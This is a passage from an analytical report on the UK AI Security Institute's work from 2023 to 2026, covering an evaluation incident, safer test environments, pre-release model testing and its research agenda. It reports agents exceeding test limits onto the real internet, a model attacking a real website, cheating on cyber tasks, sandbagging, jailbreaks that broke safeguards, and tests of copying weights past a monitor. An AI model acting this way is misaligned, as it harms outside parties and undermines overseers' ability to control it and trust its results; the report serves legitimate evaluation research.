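The institute's design choices also contributed. In several runs, staff had set up the instructions incorrectly, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going beyond the test. These errors don't fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed. The testers also hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of the institute's technical report. AISI said that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models whose developers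 had trained them to behave well.

Within an hour of the alarm, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Staff then checked all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July but went unnoticed for three days because the institute had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring picked up the data afterwards.

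The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, the code-sharing site where some of the activity took place, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there. It also planned an independent review by METR. The institute deserves credit for reporting its mistakes frankly, though it would have been hard to stay silent about an incident that involved outsiders.

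Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, said the incident underscored the "lax state of safeguards" around agent testing. The criticism is fair, since the institute already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider.

### The changes of October 2026

The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had finished the first phase of repairs and could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped with the work.

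The institute tightened its controls on internet access, and testers now have to justify allowing it for each evaluation. A fine-grained control might let an agent download a programming tool but stop it from posting messages. The institute also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. When designing evaluations, staff now check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route and limit in advance what it could do if it tried something else.

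These changes involve a trade-off, because an agent without the internet is safer to test but may do worse than a real attacker using the same model, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. The institute is trying to keep some internet access, under tight control. That October, OpenAI cut off the internet entirely while training its most capable models. It had found weaknesses in almost every service that gave its systems limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Any connection the institute leaves open could have similar weaknesses. Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

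Better-behaved models would reduce the risk, but testers can't rely on them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its human targets weren't real. AISI (2026) concluded in a post published with the study that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

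### The engineers that agent testing needs

Testing a chatbot with written questions mostly takes people who know the subject and can write them well, but a team that tests agents also has to run a secure network, manage access to powerful models, watch for intrusions in real time and check that every task works as designed. The institute has hired software engineers since 2023, but the incident showed that these jobs need as much attention as the science. They also have to continue as models change, because a setting that is safe for one generation may be unsafe for the next.

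Leaving the work to contractors wouldn't have avoided the problem. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test run for OpenAI by Irregular, a security firm that has also worked with the institute. The test environment was supposed to be offline but could reach the internet, and a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target's. The article recommends that testers record the version and settings behind every evaluation, so that a customer could find out whether a fault discovered months later had affected its results.

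The institute's next major cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Even so, when the institute published the first results in December 2026, it disclosed that an incorrect network setting had given the models a better starting position than intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

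## Testing models before release

The institute tests a new model after its developer has a nearly finished version and before customers can use it. AISI explained its procedure in October 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Soon afterwards it published results from two full exercises with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the other OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of this kind.

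### Agreeing the terms

Testing is voluntary, and how much the testers can learn depends on the access the company gives them. AISI wants both the version of each model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to switch off the filters around the model, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's own testers about their results. If it gets only the public version, it has to spend part of a short testing period breaking the safeguards before it can find out what the model can do.

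The institute may not always have had such access. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that month, that the access was probably as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess based on Anthropic's silence, but he was right that an outside tester with shallow access might fail to bring out a dangerous ability that users, with much more time and better techniques, would later find.

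The institute also wants companies to promise not to log its test questions, which could otherwise end up in a later model's training data. In return, it protects the companies' secrets. Each major AI company and each exercise has a code name, and only staff named on a list can see the material.

### Writing the report before the test

Much of the work happens before the model arrives. Staff write down which risks they are testing for, which tasks and comparisons they will use, how they will score the answers, and how they will try to bring out the model's full ability. They also draft the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can then criticise the plan while there is still time to change it.

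Scientists call it preregistration when a team decides before a test which score would be alarming. This saves time during the test and makes an awkward result harder to explain away, because the team can't easily raise the threshold after seeing the model exceed it. In 2024 the institute hoped to set such thresholds for every serious risk, but had only begun to identify them.

The testing plan has three tiers. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff move on to standard testing, which takes another week or two and includes tailored prompts, new attacks on the safeguards and some work by experts. Elevated testing, for large jumps in ability, takes several weeks and involves full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study.

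The tiers save effort, but a dangerous ability that the light tests miss won't trigger the deeper ones. AISI listed this as an open scientific question and called the whole scheme an ideal it was still working towards.

The institutes said only that they had access to Sonnet for "a limited period". In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) dated the version they tested to 10 October, 12 days before the launch. If they received it that day, they had time for light testing and some standard testing, but not for a study lasting several weeks.

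### Getting the model to do its best

The institutes ran separate tests on the upgraded Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They left safeguards out of the o1 tests, for which OpenAI supplied a version without all the protections planned for the public one. They also tested models already on the market to see what the new ones added. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early release of o1). For the o1 tests, they added the upgraded Sonnet to these comparison models.

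Staff began with a practice set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looked for faults in the set-up that were limiting the model's performance, and changed the prompts or tools. Then they ran the full test on different tasks, because tuning the set-up on the test tasks would have inflated the model's scores.

The o1 exercise shows how much this work matters. The early version often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Faults remained after the first full run, so they made more adjustments and ran everything again. o1 still succeeded in only 24% of attempts at a set of tasks involving unreliable tools, compared with 73% for o1-preview. OpenAI is unlikely to have made its model that much less capable in three months, so the tool-calling faults probably explain most of the gap. US AISI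 and UK AISI (2024) made no claim about how a version with better tool use would perform, and UK AISI said it didn't have time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

### The scores

The UK institute's cyber test had 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 32 of them private. Experts graded each challenge by the skill needed to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. Few challenges were graded at the top two levels, practitioner and expert.

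The model had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if at least one succeeded. This is fair when an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, but it produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. For example, in one of the o1 tests, an agent had to set up a program that would keep working after the agent had shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. The agent succeeded in 11% of its attempts, but at least once in ten attempts on 57% of the task's versions.

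| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
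| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% is five tasks and 29% is four, and a lead of one task could easily be luck. The clearest gain in the o1 exercise was in the American hacking test, where o1 solved every problem that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them did.

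Comparing one exercise with the next is also risky, because scores changed even though the model had not. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on 14 apprentice tasks in November and 46% on 13 in December. Solving one more task and dropping one from the list would be enough to cause that change. On the American machine-learning test, Sonnet's score fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI changed the time limits and the number of attempts.

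The tight timetable shows in the o1 report, which gives two different figures for o1's apprentice score. The figure is 46% in the opening summary, equal to the best comparison model, but 36% in the detailed results. The table above uses 36%, because the institutes also gave that figure in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

### Expert probing and jailbreaks

A failed automated test shows that the model didn't finish the task, but not how close it came. The institute's experts therefore went back to three of the harder hacking tasks with Sonnet. They gave it hints, or corrected its work when it got stuck, to find out how much human help it needed.

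Sonnet needed more help than the testers gave it. In one task, it regularly found two of the three weaknesses in a system but couldn't exploit the third, even with hints. In another, the tester supplied the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, but Sonnet still failed to write a working attack. In a third task, it found every device on a network and, once it understood the task, drew up a correct plan that it couldn't carry out. A skilled attacker might have found that plan useful, but a novice would probably have failed at the same point as Sonnet.

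Sonnet's safeguards did badly against an attack that the UK institute had tuned on the June version and used unchanged on the upgraded one. The upgraded model complied with 78% of the requests in a public set of harmful questions on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. The attack didn't make the model less capable, since its score on a hard science test only fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. A simple template that told an AI agent to carry out harmful tasks raised the agent's compliance from 13% to 84%.

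As in the institute's tests that May, an AI model judged whether the answers were harmful, but this time people checked its judgments more closely. For each combination of model, question set and attack, staff reviewed at least 80 of the answers the automated judge had marked as compliant, or all of them if there were fewer. The staff agreed with the automated judge more than 90% of the time.

### Who gets the results

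The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before each model's release. The findings became public four weeks after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the launch, but left out the results. Anthropic said in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that both institutes had tested Sonnet and that METR had made its own assessment.

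The UK institute held back its biology findings from both exercises. US AISI published its own, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions. Sonnet was weaker than human experts at planning genetic cloning and at fixing laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use standard biology software. The American testers acknowledged that these results provide little evidence about weapons, because the questions covered ordinary research.

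Ilott and Leung said the institute withholds some results because they often contain sensitive material, a reason that is hard to dispute in biology. But secrecy means the public knows least about one of the institute's main concerns, and outside scientists can't check the work for mistakes. The institute could publish more about its methods and error rates without revealing the sensitive material. Sharing results with developers can also be delicate. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell companies about findings that might be relevant to national security.

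### More models, and harder tests

In its second year, the institute roughly doubled the total number of models it had tested, from 16 to more than 30 by the end of 2025. Unless the new total was well above 30, its pace of testing new models stayed about the same.

The amount of work behind each test grew. In 2025 the institute added a test for early signs that a model could copy itself, and its alignment tests that November covered an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a model for its own bad behaviour requires different scenarios from testing whether it can help a criminal, and the 2024 exercises had included very little testing for bad behaviour. Ilott and Leung wrote that by the end of their first year, staff could also run several exercises at once.

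The institute continued to work with the Americans. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to US AISI. The model's weights were open, so the two bodies didn't need a company to grant them access. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its own results within six days in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

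On expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary. The institute also tested it in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, as The Decoder reported. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

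Counting steps made the result much more informative. If the institute had recorded only whether a model finished, the previous model, Opus 4.6, would have scored zero, and Mythos's result would have looked like a sudden jump in ability. The step count showed officials that Opus 4.6 had already got halfway through the attack. AISI had recommended this approach in 2024, arguing that a good test should give some warning before a model can do the whole task.

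The tests also gave reason to temper the excitement about Mythos. It solved more than 85% of apprentice-level challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. Its advantage was in linking many steps together. Very few people outside Anthropic could check that, because the model wasn't available to the public.

By April 2026 the institute had its own simulated networks and had already tested seven models on them, in work it published in March. It could have Mythos attempt the same attack and compare the scores straight away. The Taskforce couldn't have done this in 2023, when it relied on the judgement of experts from Trail of Bits.

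The drop from four weeks to six days overstates how much faster the testing became. The six days cover only the time from announcement to publication, and the institute may have had the model for longer. The Mythos results also covered only cyber-attacks, while the 2024 reports covered three or four areas and needed agreement between two governments. Even so, ministers had an independent assessment while people were still arguing about the announcement.

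The institute could also repeat the test with little extra effort. A newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version, and finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best systems' abilities can change with a new version of the same model. The improvement on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence for this, because with only ten attempts per version it could easily be chance. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence, because no model had finished that network before.

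### Why the institute doesn't issue certificates

A certificate would have to cover the product people use, but the institute often tests a slightly different version. The version of o1 it received had faulty tool use and incomplete safeguards, and Mythos changed after the first test. A certificate would also have to cover all the serious risks, but the UK cyber test, for example, left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which is how many real attacks begin.

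A model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks a capability, because better elicitation might have changed the result. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature to support confident assurances that a system is safe. Its tests can still show a government when a model has a dangerous capability, and whether the next model is closer to having one than the last.

Computing limits make a failure even harder to interpret. In 2024 the institutes spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost, and they acknowledged that this might understate what the models could do. The limits seemed to matter little for Sonnet at the time, because its success rate in US AISI's hacking test fell by less than 1% when the institute halved the number of steps it could take, from 100 to 50. But o1 kept solving problems after the other models had levelled off.

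By 2026, token limits had a large effect on test results. Working with the security firm Irregular, the institute found that testers need to give recent models large token budgets to see what they can do in cyber-attacks. AISI later reported that raising the limits also changed the difficulty of the tasks agents could manage. It now shows progress on "The Last Ones" against the number of tokens used, so readers can see whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out. This is a good solution but an expensive one, and a rich attacker may still spend more than a public body would.

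Cheating, which the institute found in all its cyber capability evaluations, can cause the opposite error and make a model look more skilled than it is. For example, a challenge might ask a model to break an encrypted file when the testers have left the password in a log. A model that finds the log gets full marks without showing any skill at cryptography. The result still has some value, because a real attacker would use the password too. Removing the shortcut makes the test harder, so the new scores are difficult to compare with the old ones.

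The institute's main remedy for cheating is to examine transcripts, which it did less thoroughly in 2024. It acknowledged in both joint reports that staff hadn't inspected every attempt at the software tasks. Their worry then was that correct answers were losing marks for bad formatting, but they could also have missed some cheating.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it had learned that its developer would restrict it for scoring high. Beaumont wrote that the institute was experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging. Until those methods are reliable, a low score from a model that can recognise a test deserves less trust than the same score from an older model.

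### What developers do with the findings

Developers decide whether to release their models. techUK (2024) described the institute's evaluations as early warnings, and the institute itself called them a "supplementary layer of oversight". Anthropic launched Sonnet, for example, after both institutes had told it that they could routinely get around the model's safeguards.

That wasn't necessarily reckless. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and Sonnet still failed most of the harder hacking tasks, which limited what an attacker could gain from breaking its safeguards. The same weakness would be much more serious in a model like Mythos.

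The evidence that companies act on specific faults is better. In 2025 the institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse from end to end. According to Beaumont, it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. He said its work with developers had led to "concrete mitigations".

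Neither he nor the minister who made a similar claim to Parliament in March 2026 named a particular fix. A mitigation could mean blocking one wording of an attack or, much more substantially, redesigning the filters so that the whole family of attacks fails. The institute could settle the matter by trying the old attacks on each new model and publishing how many still work. It did almost that with Sonnet in 2024, and found that the attack from June still worked in October.

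## How the mix of research changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2024 most of the institute's published research was about testing models. In 2025 the largest group was mitigation research, which tries to reduce a risk rather than measure it. The shift had begun in the summer of 2024, though press coverage treated the institute's change of name in February 2025 as the turning point.

### Three programmes compared

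For the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce prepared demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These were topics for short talks, so they are only loosely comparable to the later research programmes. In February 2024 AISI named four areas for testing. In May 2025 its *Our Research Agenda* described 11 areas of work: six risk domains, two measurement teams and three mitigation teams.

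| Autumn 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse: chemistry and biology | Dual-use Science | Split from cyber, then a new name |
| Misuse | Misuse: cyber-attacks | Cyber Misuse | Split from chemistry and biology |
| None | None | Criminal Misuse | New in February 2025 |
| Societal harm | Societal impacts | Human Influence; Societal Resilience | New name, then a split |
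| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous Systems; Control; Alignment | New name, then two extra teams for mitigation |
| Part of misuse | Safeguards | Safeguard Analysis | Separate area, then a mitigation team |
| Unpredictable progress | None | None | Heading dropped |
| None | None | Science of Evaluations | New team |
| None | None | Capabilities Post-Training | New team |

All four testing areas of February 2024 survived in some form. Unpredictable progress no longer had its own heading, but the Science of Evaluations team later took up part of the subject by planning to predict a new model's scores before testing it. The headings don't show the main loss, which was work on bias. Bias was the subject of the societal harm demonstration in 2023, but no team was working on it by May 2025.

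Mitigation had been part of AISI's plan from the start, as one of the three core functions it adopted after the summit was "foundational AI safety research". In February 2024 it said that evaluations alone weren't enough, and that it was starting research on explaining how models work, changing their behaviour and aligning them. The 2025 agenda gave this work named teams 15 months later.

### Inside the May 2025 agenda

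The cyber team first works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners to identify attacks that could do serious harm. It then works out which abilities a model would need to help with those attacks, and builds tests for them. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests. It also planned to run a human uplift study and to add simulated company networks, and it had added the networks within a year.

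The criminal misuse team was newer and its first test was much simpler. Its staff worked with other parts of government to write questions, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. They reworded the questions to make a large set, put them to various models, and had another model mark each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. AISI acknowledged that the test covered only text and single exchanges, and measured only whether a model complied. A fraudster might find the same advice with a search engine, so the team planned to compare the models' answers with what people could find online.

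The autonomous systems team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the failures that could have caused it. The team similarly breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests each. Its self-replication benchmark had 50 tasks. In one test, a model had to complete a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights without a second model detecting it.

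The same team was preparing for several kinds of sandbagging. A model might do badly when it recognised a test, behave well until it saw evidence that the date was later than any pre-release test, or misbehave so rarely that a short test would miss it. If a model misbehaved independently in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs would show no misbehaviour about 90% of the time.

The two measurement teams serve all the risk domains. Capabilities Post-Training works on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. At the time, AISI said that its agent had the best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Science of Evaluations checks claims and methods from both the institute and others. Keeping these jobs separate is sensible because researchers who have spent months raising a score aren't the best people to judge whether it is meaningful.

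AISI published very little about dual-use science, which covers scientific abilities that could also help someone make a weapon. In the agenda, AISI describes its dual-use science team in one sentence and says it won't cover the details.

The mitigation teams include Safeguard Analysis, which studies protections against misuse; Control, which looks for ways to contain models that might be misaligned; and Alignment, which tries to make models honest. The risk teams work on mitigation as well as measurement. The cyber team, for instance, built sets of harmful and harmless requests to help developers decide what their models should refuse.

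### How the institute sets priorities

In 2024 AISI had tested only for serious risks that it or a partner already had the skills to test. That limit no longer appeared in the agenda, presumably because AISI had hired more specialists. AISI now looked for risks that the most advanced models make worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It favoured mitigations that a government-backed research organisation was best placed to deliver.

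techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) described the last criterion more strictly, as work that universities and companies can't or don't do. Alignment research is a hard case for this rule. Irving left in 2026 to start a non-profit for this research, so he evidently thought that it didn't have to happen inside government.

The institute also asks how its findings would be used. They might inform ministers and national security officials, become international standards, or help a developer fix a model. AISI said the list of risks could change with advice from across government, society and the national security community, and that the subjects it was exploring included AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

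These criteria are reasonable but broad. Fraud, election manipulation and engineered viruses could all qualify. The agenda didn't rank the risks or give any team's budget or staff, so an MP couldn't have used it to find out whether the institute spent more on biology or on crime. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer, told techUK that the institute had published the agenda to explain its choices and to "galvanise other research bodies", and it was good enough for a university looking for a research topic.

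### Counting the posts

Published work is a rough measure of what the agenda left out. AISI's *Blog* lists 23 posts for 2024 and 33 for 2025. Twelve of the 56 posts are undated, but their positions between dated posts show the year.

The count below puts each post in one group by main subject, based on its title and one-line summary. A post whose summary gives two aims is grouped by the first.

- Capability evaluation covers what models can do or tend to do.
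- Evaluation method and tools covers how to test models, and the software for it.
- Mitigation research covers safeguards and other ways to prevent misuse, attacks on models, safety cases, control and alignment. Attacks belong here because the institute's own agenda puts them under its solutions teams.
- Effects on people and society covers how AI changes what users believe and do, and its wider social risks.
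- Organisation and partnerships covers progress reports, agreements, jobs, events and funding calls, whatever their subject.

| Subject | Posts in 2024 | Share | Posts in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | 4 | 17% | 5 | 15% |
| Evaluation method and tools | 6 | 26% | 7 | 21% |
| Mitigation research | 2 | 9% | 13 | 39% |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 4% | 3 | 9% |
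| Organisation and partnerships | 10 | 43% | 5 | 15% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | 33 | 100% |

Excluding organisational posts, the number of research posts rose from 13 to 28. Mitigation accounted for 11 of the 15 extra posts, and its share of the total rose from about 15% to about 46%. The combined share of the two evaluation groups fell from about 77% to about 43%, even though the number of evaluation posts rose from 10 to 12.

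Six of the 13 mitigation posts in 2025 could be counted as evaluation instead, because they describe attacks, ways to test a defence, or tools for such tests. They include a study of data poisoning, a set of principles for evaluating safeguards, and the release of ControlArena. If all six were moved, mitigation would make up 25% of the research posts in 2025, compared with 15% in 2024. That would still be an increase, but with so few posts, some of it could be chance.

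The index is also incomplete. It omits AISI's May 2024 post announcing its San Francisco office, which appears on its organisational news page. Adding that post would barely change the shares, but other posts may be missing too.

A bigger problem is that counting posts doesn't measure how much work went into each one. A post announcing an experiment with more than 76,000 participants counts the same as a call for conference papers. Secrecy also distorts the count. The dual-use science team could be one of the largest in the institute and still hardly appear. The same is true of pre-deployment testing, since only one post summary in 2025 named the models whose behaviour the institute had tested. The count therefore probably understates evaluation in both years, and can't show how staff divided their time.

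Research papers would be a useful second measure. AISI (2025) said it would present ten at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control. A single blog post announced all ten, so counting posts can understate how much research AISI did. Ten papers at one conference can't show a trend, though.

### Possible causes

In late 2023, AI models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time, and two years later AISI put the figure at 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could do tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Tests that were hard in 2023 were no longer much use, which explains the agenda's plans for simulated networks and longer tasks.

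Better models don't explain the growth in mitigation research as easily, because the institute could have responded with harder tests alone. But they could plausibly have contributed. The institute's staff could get around the safeguards of every model they had tested, so officials would learn little from another failure, while a better defence would be very useful. Models improved throughout the period, so the timing of the growth doesn't show whether better models caused it.

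The arrival of new research leaders fits the dates better. Irving started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that the institute set up a safety case team shortly afterwards and later split it into several teams. The first post on safety cases in the index is dated 23 August 2024, and the second is from November. They were the only mitigation posts that year.

Irving's reason for the split was that some risks are much better understood than others. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards that the institute can try to break. When the institute began its control research, no developer had such safeguards, so staff had to simulate them and then attack the simulated versions. Alignment was even less settled. One team would have struggled to do all three kinds of work.

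But the institute hired Irving because it wanted this kind of research and he could lead it, so his arrival wasn't an independent cause. Hogarth announced the appointment in the same report as the promise to look beyond evaluations.

AISI's work on societal impacts also changed after Chris Summerfield took charge of it in February 2024. That month, AISI said it would build on its bias study with more realistic tests and pay particular attention to effects on people's psychology and beliefs. By October, the examples it gave of societal impacts were whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI gives safe advice.

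The programme changed little at first after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. AISI still gave the same four priorities for testing in October, and *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* listed much the same subjects in November. The election probably delayed some publications. The index has nothing between 20 May and 23 August, a period that includes the campaign, when civil servants usually avoid announcements. Labour's main influence on the research came in February 2025, through its technology secretary.

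### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that AI would bring growth only if businesses could trust it, which required the government to deal with the security risks. He said hackers working for states were using AI to write malicious code, and that thieves had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call.

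Kyle said the new name brought the institute into line with "what most people would expect" it to be doing. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Kyle called the loss of control over advanced AI potentially "catastrophic", so his idea of security covered more than crime and hostile states.

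The UK government made this description a rule for future work, saying in its press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also launched the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects including child sexual abuse images. Reports of AI-generated abuse material had quadrupled in a year, according to figures Kyle cited from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online.

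Ten days later, Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would continue to deal with bias in other ways. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new methods of tackling bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the whole economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

### The dispute over the name

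In the press release, Kyle called the renaming a "renewed focus" but said that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth, still its chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focused on". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to keep working closely with the institute, though in a press release that also announced his company's agreement with the government.

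The technology press was more sceptical. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded that the institute would drop its work on bias and free speech to focus on cybersecurity and crime. It took the change as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would pursue growth through innovation unhampered by regulation. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. The AI Now Institute objected instead to the AI Security Institute's closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

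Kyle and Hogarth overstated how little had changed. The Taskforce had built its own test of bias in career advice and shown the results at Bletchley, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that priorities had "always" been about security. But the critics were wrong to treat February 2025 as the end of this work. The February 2024 post describing the Bletchley demonstrations is the only entry in the index for those two years whose title or summary mentions bias. The 2024 testing plan had nothing on freedom of speech, so the minister was ruling out work the institute hadn't planned.

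There is a good argument for leaving bias out. People disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, and an institute that appeared to take sides could lose the trust it needs for its work on weapons and cyber-attacks. A small organisation also has to turn down some worthwhile subjects.

However, the careers test shows that researchers can measure bias without deciding whether it is acceptable. Ministers could have decided whether the differences it found mattered, just as they decide what to do about a model that is good at hacking. The alternatives Kyle named don't replace this work, because he didn't say that either would test frontier models before release. The institute was unusual in having access to such models, and the government had told it not to focus on using that access to measure bias.

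### Before and after the new name

The growth in mitigation research was well under way by February 2025. None of the three research posts from before the 2024 election was about mitigation, compared with four of the 12 (33%) published between the election and the renaming. One of those four, on principles for testing safeguards, came out ten days before Kyle's speech. After the renaming, 11 of 26 posts (42%) were about mitigation, an increase too small to attribute to the new name.

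The institute became more explicit about mitigation that spring. On 11 March it published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and techUK reported that a new Challenge Fund would pay for outside research on similar subjects. In May the agenda included a separate section for the mitigation teams. Kyle may have encouraged this, but he hadn't presented the renaming as a move from measuring risks to reducing them.

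Research on society expanded, although TechRadar's description of the new remit suggested otherwise. AISI's single research area on society in 2024 became two teams, and the institute described its work on societal resilience as new for 2025. It had begun preparing for this work in October 2024, when it invited applications for grants in "systemic AI safety", which concerns how society as a whole copes with AI. It also kept working on misinformation, and in September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

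In his review of 2025, Beaumont wrote that the institute had shifted to a "clearer, more focused remit" reflected in its new name. What the remit excluded was clearer, but its scope was hardly narrower. The programme still covered almost everything it had in 2024, and now also covered crime, the labour market and the stability of financial markets.

The criminal misuse team was the change that resulted most directly from the renaming. Under misuse, the February 2024 testing plan had covered only chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The team began on the day of Kyle's speech. Its first test only checked whether a model would comply, and the team later improved on it. In early 2026 AISI published a method for measuring how much AI models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

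## Research on safeguards, safety cases and alignment

While Geoffrey Irving was deciding whether to join the institute, he asked what he would work on if other staff were already covering evaluations. When asked for his own ideas, he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. When he started in April 2024, most of the technical work was still testing models' capabilities and safeguards. By October he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a stated setting.

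The institute set up a safety case team shortly after he arrived. That August, it argued that capability tests were enough for the models of the day because those models couldn't cause the worst disasters, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Once a model could cause one, its developer would have to show that safety measures were preventing it, and nobody yet knew how to show that convincingly. To judge such arguments, the institute had to study those measures.

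The team planned to write "sketches", detailed drafts of parts of a safety case for models that didn't exist yet. Many of the details would be guesses, but AISI thought critics would find flaws more easily in a detailed draft than in general statements. It had already started work with two leading AI companies and several research groups. Redwood Research, for example, was helping with AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was looking at the types of evidence a safety case could use.

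### How an inability argument works

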